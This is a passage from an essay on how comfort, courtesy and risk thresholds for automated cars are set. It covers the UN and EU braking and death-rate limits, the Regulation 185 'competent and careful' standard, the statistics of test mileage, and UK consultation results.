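If a car at 100 km/h moves in front of one at 130 km/h, the three terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, a total of 42.7 metres. Tightening the braking limit from 3 to 2 m/s² raises the total to 48.5 metres. Allowing the other driver 1.4 seconds to react instead of 0.4 raises it to 51.0 metres. The assumed reaction time can therefore affect the total more than the braking limit does, although only the braking limit looks like a measure of courtesy.

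The formula also treats anyone approaching faster than 130 km/h as if they were driving at 130. In the example, a driver doing 160 km/h would have to brake at about 3.9 m/s² to avoid a collision, with no gap to spare. The drafters presumably decided that someone driving that fast cannot expect others to allow fully for their speed. A survey of ratings could not settle how much others should allow, since that depends on what drivers owe each other.

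UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car at up to 130 km/h. Under the regulation, the car should first aim not to make an approaching vehicle slow down, particularly when the lane change is not urgent. Where some braking is necessary and no more specific traffic rule applies, the regulation again caps it at 3.0 m/s², with a one-second gap. The calculation may assume that braking starts after 0.4 seconds only if the car detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving sideways, before crossing into the other lane. Otherwise, it must allow 1.4 seconds.

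If the car detects no vehicle behind it, it must assume that one is approaching from just beyond sensor range, at 30 km/h above the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower. This allows for more speeding by other drivers than Regulation 79 does.

When an automated car has to bring itself to a safe stop in an emergency, the regulators' limit on how hard it can make the driver behind brake rises to 3.7 m/s². The remaining gap can be as short as half a second if the car is moving towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder. The driver behind feels the same deceleration whatever the reason for it, but the limit is higher because the automated car needs the space more. So even the regulators' limit depends on circumstances as well as on braking.

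The 3 m/s² figure was also negotiated. Minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, record that a UN working party had long been divided over carmakers' proposed changes to these lane-change rules, and that Germany proposed amending the paragraph containing the limit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021) lists an amendment that introduced a "tolerance factor" for critical situations. Other engineers have chosen higher and lower values, such as 4 m/s² in MOBIL and 2.75 m/s² in Wongpiromsarn's planner.

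### Courtesy and clearance

A cutoff of zero for imposed braking is impractical, although it looks like the most natural choice because a car that slows nobody down has clearly not been rude in that respect. Under the formula in Regulation 79, when the approaching car is faster, the required distance in the example grows from 43 metres at a cutoff of 3 m/s² to 66 metres at 1 m/s² and 101 metres at 0.5 m/s², and no distance is enough at zero.

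The experiment in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* showed that people do not always rate the least demanding car as the most considerate. Sun and colleagues' work on courteous cars does not settle how much weight the other driver should get. Neither study measured how ratings change with the amount of braking a merge imposes on the following car. To measure this, researchers would have to put people in the following car and have them rate many merges of varying severity, ideally both when the merging car had a good reason and when it did not.

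Traffic rules again give definite numbers for the clearance around cyclists and pedestrians. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph, and more at higher speeds. German law requires 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres outside them. These round figures are easy for drivers to remember, but a cyclist is unlikely to feel safe at 1.51 metres and unsafe at 1.49. The larger clearances on faster roads show that the comfortable distance depends on speed, so a single limit will be too lax on some roads or too strict on others.

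Judgments of comfort and politeness also depend on where the observer is. Annotators in the *Reasonable Crowd* study preferred a car that did not change lanes for pedestrians who were off the road, but they were watching a video from outside the scene, and the pedestrians might have preferred the lane change.

### The cost of excessive caution

If courtesy were free, a designer could settle the uncertainty by choosing a very strict limit. But a car that insists on a large gap may wait a long time for one. Suppose a car has stopped at the end of a slip road and traffic passes at random, with one car every 3 seconds on average. A standard result in traffic theory gives the average wait for a gap of T seconds as

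3 · (e^(T/3) − 1 − T/3) seconds.

The average wait is about 2 seconds for a 3-second gap, 8 seconds for a 5-second gap and 32 seconds for an 8-second gap. Holding out for a slightly longer gap, out of politeness to the driver in the other lane, can therefore make the drivers queuing on the slip road wait much longer.

Caution can also cause crashes. In the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated cars, the automated car is often hit from behind. Unexpected braking is a plausible contributor, but this pattern does not show that the automated cars were too cautious, because cars of all kinds get hit from behind while waiting in traffic. In 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department logged dozens of incidents in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, often by stopping in place. A stationary car imposes no braking while it waits and does not jolt its passenger,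 so it would meet every comfort and courtesy limit in this section even while blocking a fire engine.

For cars travelling at up to 60 km/h, UN Regulation 157 requires a following gap that grows with speed, from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts into that gap, the car must restore it without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. One reason is to avoid string instability, in which each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front and a small slowdown grows into a jam.

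### What human driving can and cannot reveal

Another approach is to infer the limit from how people drive. Drivers take account of passengers, other cars and the need to get somewhere without having to quantify them. Recordings of their driving are easier to collect than ratings and also show which values are ordinary. De Winkel and colleagues cite an American study in which 99% of acceleration events were below 2.85 m/s². In their own recordings in The Hague, 99% were below 2.2 m/s².

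But choosing the 99th percentile is the same kind of decision as choosing what share of passengers to satisfy. Both figures are also above the level that the simulator participants called "terrible". Drivers sometimes brake harder than anyone finds comfortable because the alternative is worse, and a recording does not show why they braked. The driver also expects the braking, while a passenger reading a book does not.

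Recordings may not show whether drivers have a limit. In the earlier stopping example, a fixed limit and a fixed penalty produce the same braking from 10 m/s and differ only at other speeds, so a researcher needs recordings from many speeds to tell them apart. If people had a natural cutoff, their braking should cluster just below one value across many situations. Recordings of a driver who never needs to brake harder than 1.5 m/s² provide no evidence about what that driver would do if harder braking were needed.

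DRIVE, the method of Geng and colleagues, learns a cost φ from recordings from intersections, but they still have to choose a threshold for that cost, which they set at 0.05. In their model, the probability of a movement is proportional to exp(−φ). Since exp(−0.05) is about 0.95, the threshold should admit only movements at least 95% as likely as a zero-cost movement from the same starting point.

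The tests give little reason to prefer 0.05 to another value. On a second set of intersection recordings, all four planners broke the learned constraint at most 0.08% of the time. One never broke it, although it violated the limits on speed and movement 32% of the time. There were also no violations of the learned constraint on motorways and roundabouts, which were not in the training data. Geng and colleagues take this as a sign that the constraint generalises well, but a constraint too lax to rule much out would give the same result.

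Horn and colleagues based driving profiles on a chauffeur, as someone who drives well for others, but their participants did not rate these profiles significantly higher than the standard one. Human driving can rule out limits that nobody drives by, but it does not show which of the remaining limits passengers would choose.

### Building the limit into the available actions

*Comfort by Construction* (2026) shows what a planner does with a comfort limit once someone has chosen it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues take their three profiles (public transport, normal and aggressive) from earlier research. The public transport profile is based on when standing passengers lose their balance. This is a physical event and arguably the nearest thing to a natural cutoff in this area, but it is of little use in a car, where everyone is seated.

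The simulated car normally chooses from 91 commands, each pairing one of 7 accelerations with one of 13 steering rates. Every tenth of a second, the new method calculates which commands would keep both acceleration and jerk within the profile. The allowed range of steering shrinks with speed because sideways acceleration grows with the square of speed. If sideways acceleration is limited to 2 m/s², a typical car can turn its front wheels about 3 degrees at 10 m/s but only about a third of a degree at 30 m/s.

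A simple way to enforce the limit is to replace any command outside the allowed range with the nearest one inside it. At high speed, this turns many of the 13 steering commands into the same one, so the car loses fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead spread all 91 commands across the allowed range at every step, so each remains distinct and none breaks the limit. The middle command repeats the previous action whenever that is still allowed.

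Without limits, the trained cars exceeded even the aggressive profile's limits in well over a quarter of driving steps. The new method almost eliminated these violations. Compared with simply moving commands to the nearest allowed value, it raised the share of cars that reached their goal by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and under the normal profile slightly more cars collided (2.27% against 2.12%).

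The cars did not stay well within the limit. Under the aggressive profile, they spent about 74% of their driving steps accelerating or braking harder than the normal profile allows, and about half with more jerk than it allows. Nothing discouraged this, because their simple reward included no term for comfort. Passengers would presumably dislike such a ride long before it broke a limit, although none rated it. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest combining a hard limit that excludes extreme movements with a reward that shapes the driving style within it.

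## How regulators define acceptable risk

Ratings can help a designer set a comfort limit, but no passenger can feel the difference between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-ten-million risk of death. Regulators therefore have to define acceptable risk another way. They can set a numerical limit, such as a maximum rate of deaths per hour of driving, or require the automated car to drive at least as well as a reference human driver.

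A numerical limit on risk is the same for every manufacturer. Engineers can use it to work out how much risk to allow in a single manoeuvre, and anyone can compare it with a fleet's safety record. By setting such a limit, the regulator also admits that some deaths will happen.

An assessor can apply a reference-driver standard to a single piece of driving, before anyone gets hurt. British law already defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The standard also covers faults that rarely show up in death statistics, such as passing a cyclist too closely.

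European Union rules and new United Nations rules both use human drivers as a reference for acceptable risk, although the European rules are usually cited for their numerical limit and the United Nations rules for their reference driver.

### The European figure and its legal status

The European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, comes from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. The regulation governs the approval of fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods in a defined area or along a fixed route, and of cars that park themselves.

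The binding text, paragraph 7.1.1 of Annex II, requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, the conditions it must meet for the remaining risk to count as acceptable. The paragraph gives no figure. Where the information exists, the manufacturer must take account of accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. The 10⁻⁷ appears in a footnote to the words "accident data". It is an "indicative" criterion that "could be considered" when automated vehicles first come to market, and is based on EU accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars. The footnote also lets manufacturers use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

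A car's predicted rate, whether 2 × 10⁻⁷ or 5 × 10⁻⁸, therefore does not by itself determine whether the car is legal. European law requires the absence of "unreasonable risk", which Article 2 defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

Which human drivers to use for comparison is less clear. Article 2 refers to a manually driven vehicle, while paragraph 7.1.1 mentions careful driving. If drunk, distracted and reckless drivers accounted for a fifth of all driving hours and 60% of deaths, everyone else would cause 40% of the deaths in 80% of the hours, which is half the average rate. If the average for all drivers were 10⁻⁷, a limit based on careful drivers would therefore be 5 × 10⁻⁸.

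The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking. Article 1 lists every change, and none is to Annex II of the original regulation, so paragraph 7.1.1 and its footnote still stand. The new rules require self-parking cars, which may go no faster than 30 km/h, to avoid colliding with anything that cuts in, crosses or stands in their path. The approval authority, rather than the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests.

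The original regulation also sets much firmer limits on individual manoeuvres than on deaths. An inspector can check such limits on a test track in an afternoon. When an automated car turns into a road ahead of traffic with priority, the calculation allows for that traffic braking at no more than 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers must normally keep its combined horizontal acceleration within 2.4 m/s² and its jerk within 5 m/s³, but it may exceed both limits in an emergency.

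### Combining the risks that remain

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) as voluntary guidance on meeting the regulation. The guidance starts from the fact that explicit requirements cannot cover every situation, so a car may pass every prescribed test and still meet rare conditions in which it cannot avoid a collision. Under the guidance, the manufacturer estimates the risk that remains in each such situation, combines these estimates into a global residual risk for one kind of harm, such as deaths, and compares the result with a reference value.

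The simplest way to combine them is to multiply how often each situation occurs by the chance that it kills someone, then add the results. The figures here are invented.

| Situation | Occurrences per hour | Chance of a death each time | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in sharply | 10⁻² | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A pedestrian steps out from behind a van | 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
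| Low sun blinds the camera at a crossing | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |

The total is 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is below 10⁻⁷. But Ciuffo and colleagues warn that simply adding residual risks "can lead to wrong conclusions and is not suitable", because the remaining dangerous cases will mostly occur in rare conditions.

The table shows how that can happen. The pedestrian may step out while low sun is blinding the camera. If this happens once in a million hours and kills someone one time in 20, it adds 5 × 10⁻⁸ and raises the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, over the limit. The low-sun estimate also depends on very few observations, and if it is ten times too low, that row alone uses up the whole allowance. The table also omits any situation that nobody has thought of.

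The guidance describes three better methods, which manufacturers can combine. One simulates many variations of each scenario, including the limitations of the car's sensors, and weights the results by how often each scenario occurs where the car will operate. Another replays complete recordings of earlier test drives with a particular version of the software, and compares the estimated rate and severity of collisions with human benchmarks.

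The third uses real driving but divides a rare failure into more common parts. Suppose a hazard arises once in 100 hours, and the camera and the radar each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard at a rate of

10⁻² × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Testing each sensor separately takes about 3,000 hazards without a miss, or 300,000 hours of driving. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 300 million hours. The shorter test works only if the sensors' misses are independent. If the radar misses one in ten of the hazards that the camera misses, the combined rate is 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher, and the separate tests would not reveal it. Ciuffo and colleagues accept the method only where the system's design supports a degree of independence.

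### Deaths per hour, kilometre or trip

Ciuffo and colleagues describe the footnote's figure as "merely one example". A manufacturer may instead use deaths per kilometre or per trip, injury rate, collision rate or impact energy. The manufacturer also chooses the human-driven service to compare with, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle, and has to justify the choice.

Whether a car meets a risk limit can depend on whether the limit is set per trip, per kilometre or per hour. Suppose a robotaxi takes 30 minutes over a journey that a taxi driver completes in 20, with the same chance of a death on each trip. The two are equally safe per trip and per kilometre, but the robotaxi's death rate per hour is a third lower because it is slower. An hourly limit therefore favours slow, cautious driving, which delays passengers and the drivers stuck behind them.

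Accident data are also an imperfect basis for setting a threshold. The guidance notes that authorities count accidents differently and miss some, and that people involved in fatal crashes do not represent the average competent and careful driver. It suggests that manufacturers compensate with a stricter threshold. It also suggests tightening the criteria over time and allowing for the public's lower tolerance of crashes involving automated vehicles. It doesn't specify how much stricter the threshold should be, so two manufacturers could follow the guidance and set different limits.

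### Principles for setting a criterion

ISO 21448 (2022) is the international standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but cannot detect a pedestrian against low sun. It requires developers to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, and then a validation target, such as a number of test hours, that would show they have met the criterion. The standard prescribes no value for either, but it refers to several established principles from which a manufacturer can derive its own criterion.

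ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a principle from British safety law. It requires a developer to keep reducing risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose adding a sensor to 100,000 cars costs $500 per car, or $50 million in total. If the sensors would prevent ten deaths, they cost $5 million per death prevented. That is less than half the official US value of a statistical life that Knox and colleagues cite, so the developer should fit them. If they would prevent only one death per 200,000 cars, the cost is $100 million per death prevented, and the developer could reasonably leave them out. British practice also sets an upper limit on risk that developers may not exceed, however much money they would save, so ALARP needs a threshold too.

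The GAMAB principle (*globalement au moins aussi bon*), which comes from French railways, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Because it compares total harm, a system can pass while increasing the risk to one group. For example, if human-driven taxis kill 1.5 occupants and 0.5 cyclists in ten million hours, and robotaxis kill 0.5 occupants and 1 cyclist, the robotaxis pass because total deaths fall from 2 to 1.5, even though cyclist deaths double.

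Under the minimum endogenous mortality principle, a new technology should not noticeably raise the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, for children and young teenagers in developed countries. The usual calculation assumes that each person depends on about 20 technical systems and allows each system a twentieth of that rate, or 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year. For someone who rides in an automated car for an hour a day, that is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour of travel.

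A positive risk balance requires automated driving to do less harm in total than human driving would. If human drivers would have seriously injured 100 people over some distance and automated cars injure 80, the balance is positive, even if a human would easily have avoided 15 of those 80 injuries. An industry paper published by BMW Group compares automated driving with average human driving, which is an easier standard than careful driving.

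These principles can give different results for the same car. A car that causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and replaces human drivers who cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ satisfies GAMAB and has a positive risk balance. It fails ALARP if a cheap sensor would prevent many of the remaining deaths. It also fails the mortality test for a passenger who rides for an hour a day if that passenger bears most of the risk, because 365 hours at 10⁻⁷ per hour add up to 3.65 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

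Some acceptance criteria contain no number. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, bases its criteria on the principles that new automated vehicles should not expose road users to unreasonable risk and should support the goal of making road transport safe for everyone. Neither principle would help an assessor decide a close case.

### The reference driver in the new UN rules

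On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. The UK Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) quotes Regulation 185 as requiring, "as a general concept", a level of safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful ...".

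The phrase is older than Regulation 185. A copy of UN Regulation 157 on the legal website Lexploria uses it as a fallback for conditions that the more specific requirements do not cover. Regulation 185 makes it the general standard, and most of that regulation's detail concerns how manufacturers show that they meet the standard.

The main document is the safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. For the merge, a manufacturer might claim that its cars do not endanger traffic already on the motorway. It could argue that the planner merges ahead of another car only if the predicted chance of making that car brake harder than 3 m/s² is at most 5%. The evidence would include simulations, track tests and road tests. An assessor could then ask why the manufacturer chose 3 m/s² and 5%, since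 the planning papers mostly leave these values to the user.

Manufacturers also need a safety management system, the company's own procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that auditors must check this system. Once the cars are in service, manufacturers have to monitor them and report on their performance. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said the rules rely more on these three elements than on strict test methods and pass-or-fail criteria.

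The case for this approach is that no fixed list of tests can anticipate every system or road, and engineers may design a car to pass a known test without making it drive better elsewhere. The drawback is that manufacturers propose much of the standard their own cars must meet. An approval authority can reject a weak argument, but needs expert staff to recognise one.

The accompanying guidance deliberately leaves the "competent and careful" standard open. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed on 31 May 2026 that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the standard, taking account of national differences. Manufacturers could compare the car with a reference driver, for example by simulating how such a driver would respond to the same hazard. Or they could take a behaviour-based approach, such as checking that the car keeps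 a safe gap and slows down near a school.

A revised proposal from July, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, adds that manufacturers may combine approaches and that none should be presumed better than the others. It also says that data on human drivers should be selected and processed carefully. A separate proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would state that the examples in the guidance are not compulsory and that assessors must judge each safety case on its own merits.

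In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineering body SAE proposes that a performance problem on the road should count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. Someone would still have to decide what levels of frequency and severity are unacceptable.

### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, which started a six-month period for objections. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object. UN News said it would take effect "roughly one month" after the June vote, which doesn't fit this procedure.

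Regulation 185 will apply in every country that belongs to the 1958 agreement, except those that object or give notice that they will not apply it yet. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the agreement and supported the new rules, but the final list of countries applying them depends on the notices governments send before the deadline. Australia also belongs but does not issue type approvals.

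The United States, Canada and China belong only to a separate 1998 agreement, which covers the global technical regulation. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each member of the agreement is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and must give reasons if it finds that it cannot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA began consulting on updated voluntary guidance in July 2026, and comments are open until July 2027. China is preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the global draft. In Canada, the rules become enforceable only after domestic rulemaking, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*.

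The guidance on competent and careful driving may arrive after the regulation. Its drafters submitted a version to the UN forum in November 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists March 2027 as the intended adoption date.

### How much driving would prove the European figure?

If a car's true death rate is λ per hour, the chance of no deaths in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁷, a manufacturer needs enough driving without a death that a car at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of matching it:

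T = ln(20) ÷ 10⁻⁷ ≈ 30 million hours.

At an average of 50 km/h, 30 million hours of driving covers 1.5 billion kilometres. The EU's small-series scheme limits registrations of each type of fully automated vehicle to 1,500 a year. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, would take about four and a half years to reach 30 million hours. By January 2025, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, according to the Department for Transport. At an assumed average of 20 mph, that is 2.8 million hours, less than a tenth of the 30 million.

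A test that allows no deaths would also fail most good cars. A car whose true death rate is half the limit still has a 78% chance of at least one death in 30 million hours. Allowing some deaths would make such a car more likely to pass, but the test would need much more driving to keep the same 95% confidence.

| Deaths allowed | Driving needed (million hours) | Chance that a car with half the permitted rate passes |
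|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 47 | 31% |
| 5 | 105 | 57% |
| 12 | 194 | 82% |

These figures assume that the software, the roads and the traffic stay the same. But manufacturers update the software repeatedly, and evidence from an old version may not apply to the new one. Replaying recorded drives with the new software helps, but other road users in a recording do not respond to what the new software does differently.

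Demonstrating the rate of a more frequent event takes less driving. A manufacturer could demonstrate an injury rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in about 300,000 hours. But to infer a death rate from it, the manufacturer must assume a ratio of injuries to deaths, which may differ between automated cars and human drivers. For example, an automated car that rarely speeds but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian could cause few injuries, of which an unusual share are fatal.

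Near misses are more frequent still. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in American driving data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A manufacturer can use measures like these to detect that a fleet is becoming more dangerous, but a good score does not establish how many near misses correspond to one death.

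The European figure is therefore better suited to judging a large fleet already in service than to deciding whether to let the first cars onto the road. Before launch, a manufacturer can show that it meets the figure only by using a model, and an approval authority that accepts the result also accepts the model's assumptions.

### Would two assessors agree on "careful"?

If a standard depends on a reference driver, assessors can apply it on the first day, but they may apply it in different ways.

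Take a car that is closing at 60 km/h on a vehicle that cuts in front of it. To avoid a collision, the time to collision at that moment must be at least

v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2,

where v is the difference in speed, β the braking, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. With braking of 6 m/s² and 0.3 seconds for the brakes, a human who reacts in 0.75 seconds needs 2.29 seconds. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 3.04. If the other vehicle cuts in at 2.5 seconds and the automated car hits it, an assessor with the first driver in mind will fail the car, and an assessor with the second will call the crash unavoidable.

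Regulators can remove this disagreement by fixing the reference driver's characteristics. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that UN Regulation 157 supplies two models for separating preventable crashes from unpreventable ones in three types of motorway event. Two assessors who use the same model and data should reach the same verdict. But someone has to choose the reaction time, and a small change in it moves some crashes from one category to the other. The EU regulation uses no human reference driver here. It assumes that an automated car reacts in 0.1 seconds, which lowers the required time to 1.64 seconds. An automated car could therefore match a careful human in this situation and still break the EU rule.

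A simple reaction-time model also leaves out much of what makes a driver careful. A good driver may notice a car drifting towards the lane marking and avoid an emergency by easing off before it cuts in, but this kind of judgement is harder to specify than to recognise.

No one seems to have published a test comparing assessors' verdicts under Regulation 185. The nearest evidence is the *Reasonable Crowd* study. Where 95% of its annotators chose the same drive, two of them picked at random would agree about 90% of the time. Where the majority was 70%, that falls to 58%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Trained assessors with a full safety case should do better, but difficult approvals will depend on how they resolve conflicts between rules, as choices in that study's scenarios did.

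The text of Regulation 185 may add to the disagreement. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Governments can correct these mismatches by redrafting, but people would still disagree about how careful a careful driver is, and approval authorities in different countries could reach different answers.

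## How far the public, industry and safety groups disagree about safe enough

The British government and its law reform advisers have consulted repeatedly on how safe automated vehicles should be, and the answers conflict. Respondents disagree about how much safer than a human driver the car must be, and about what to measure, such as total deaths or the deaths in each group of road users. People also use "safe" and "risk" in different senses, so they can agree on a standard and still disagree about whether a car meets it.

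### Three candidate standards

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. The Department for Transport lists the three standards they put to consultation:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver.

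Some invented numbers show how these standards differ. Suppose that over some distance average drivers have 100 crashes and careful drivers have 60. A car that has 70 crashes meets the average-driver standard but fails the careful-driver one. A car that has 50 crashes and is to blame for five meets both but fails the fault standard. The fault standard can also be more lenient than the other two. If a car keeps braking for no good reason and other drivers run into the back of it 110 times, those drivers may get all the blame. The car could then pass the fault standard and fail the other two.

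Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. In January 2022 the Commissions left this political choice to the transport secretary, recommending a law that would require the secretary to publish a standard.

The government of the time then proposed "competent and careful" as the standard. In its consultation, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one or that meeting it would reduce collisions. A for-or-against question groups people who find the standard too low with those who find it too high, so the 39% were not all asking for more safety.

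The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 narrowed the choice by requiring a statement of safety principles that aims for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety than Britain would otherwise have. The government can still choose between "equivalent" and "higher".

### The 2025 call for evidence

Between June and September 2025, the government asked for evidence on what the principles should contain. The Department for Transport received 80 responses, 15 from individuals and 65 from organisations. The organisations included 11 safety and road-user groups, nine insurers, seven trade bodies and seven vehicle developers or manufacturers. No disability group or academic institution responded.

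The closed questions covered the government's approach and the scope of the principles. The table shows six of them.

| Proposal | Answers | Agreed | Disagreed | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed use of the principles before deployment | 53 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| Proposed use in setting safety requirements before deployment | 54 | 41% | 26% | 33% |
| Proposed use after deployment | 60 | 57% | 13% | 30% |
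| Include a principle on equality and fairness | 59 | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Apply that principle to all road users | 55 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| Leave out cyber resilience, explainability and driving without human monitoring | 61 | 61% | 26% | 13% |

No closed question asked whether the standard should be equivalent to careful and competent driving or higher. Respondents could discuss this only in free text, and the department summarised their answers with phrases such as "a number" and "some", so readers cannot tell how many of the 58 who commented on the equivalent standard thought it was too low.

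A count of responses would have been weak evidence of public opinion, because the respondents chose whether to take part. If every developer and trade body had opposed a higher standard and every safety group had supported one, the count would have been 14 to 11 against, and four more letters from safety groups would have reversed the result.

Those who wanted a higher standard than careful and competent driving said that it is not demanding even for people, and that adopting it implies accepting the current number of deaths. They also said that it is too low for a machine that never gets tired or distracted, and that the public will not trust automated cars unless they are clearly safer. Some pointed to rail and aviation, where the public already expects a much higher standard than it does of drivers.

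These arguments use different kinds of threshold. *Safe Enough* (Blumenthal, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2020), a study by the research organisation RAND that drew on stakeholder interviews and a public survey, distinguishes thresholds based on human driving, on what the technology could achieve and on an absolute goal. "Careful and competent" is based on human driving, while the argument from tirelessness is about what the technology could achieve. Some respondents preferred an absolute goal, Vision Zero, which aims to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries.

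Respondents who opposed a higher standard said it would mean longer checks, higher costs, fewer companies and less investment in Britain. Some said nobody had defined such a standard in measurable terms. One warned that other road users might find the cars too cautious.

Their main argument is that delay leads to more deaths, but whether it does depends on how companies respond. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on the journeys that automated cars could take over. Cars that are 20% safer could launch now and save 20 lives a year. A stricter rule would delay the launch by three years but produce cars that are 50% safer, which would save 50 lives a year. After five years, both approaches would have saved 100 lives, and from then on the stricter rule would have saved more. But if the cars launched now also became 50% safer after three years, the stricter rule would save 60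 fewer lives in total.

An earlier RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), simulated many possible futures. In most of them, allowing cars 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. That supports early deployment if the cars keep improving on the road. The department expects a higher standard to delay deployment but doesn't estimate by how long or whether the cars would be safer as a result.

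### What workshop participants accepted

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops that the government commissioned to hear from people who would not normally answer a consultation. The consultancy DG Cities and its partners brought together 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers.

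Before the workshops, 33 of 87 people (38%) said that "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for judging the safety of automated vehicles. Afterwards, 61 of 84 (73%) did. Most of the change came from people making up their minds. The number who were unsure fell from 39 to 14, while the number who said no fell from 15 to 9.

The organisers showed participants a graph of driving quality that placed careful and competent driving well above average driving. People accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was well above average, and the report acknowledges that the graph may have won more support than the phrase "careful and competent" would have alone. Even then, participants disagreed about how high the standard was. In Stirling, some non-drivers equated it with the best 5% of drivers, while one thought that half of all drivers met it.

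The report recommends making clear that the benchmark means the standard of "the very best drivers". The government's draft principles are less demanding. They call for comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted British drivers who follow traffic rules, a description that could fit most people on an ordinary drive. The 73% is therefore weak evidence of support for the government's proposed standard.

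Experience on the road also affected people's views. Most participants in the driver groups thought most British drivers were careful and competent, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester did. When the organisers presented casualty figures, people mostly became surer of what they already thought. Those who trusted other drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while those who didn't trust them thought it was high.

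In the rural groups, non-drivers wanted automated cars to follow the Highway Code with no deviation, except to avoid an accident. Drivers wanted the cars to cross road markings where a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to be so cautious that they frustrated everyone else. A planner that treats the Code as a hard constraint would come closer to what the non-drivers wanted, while one that ranks the Code's rules by priority would suit the drivers better.

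Participants agreed more about who should check the cars. Of the 84, 35 said they would most trust independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world casualty data and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Participants particularly distrusted information directly from manufacturers. Electronic Specifier's *Drivers lack proper ADAS understanding with new purchases* reports a similar result from DG Cities research, in which only 30% of the public trusted manufacturers to assess themselves.

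### The draft principles of June 2026

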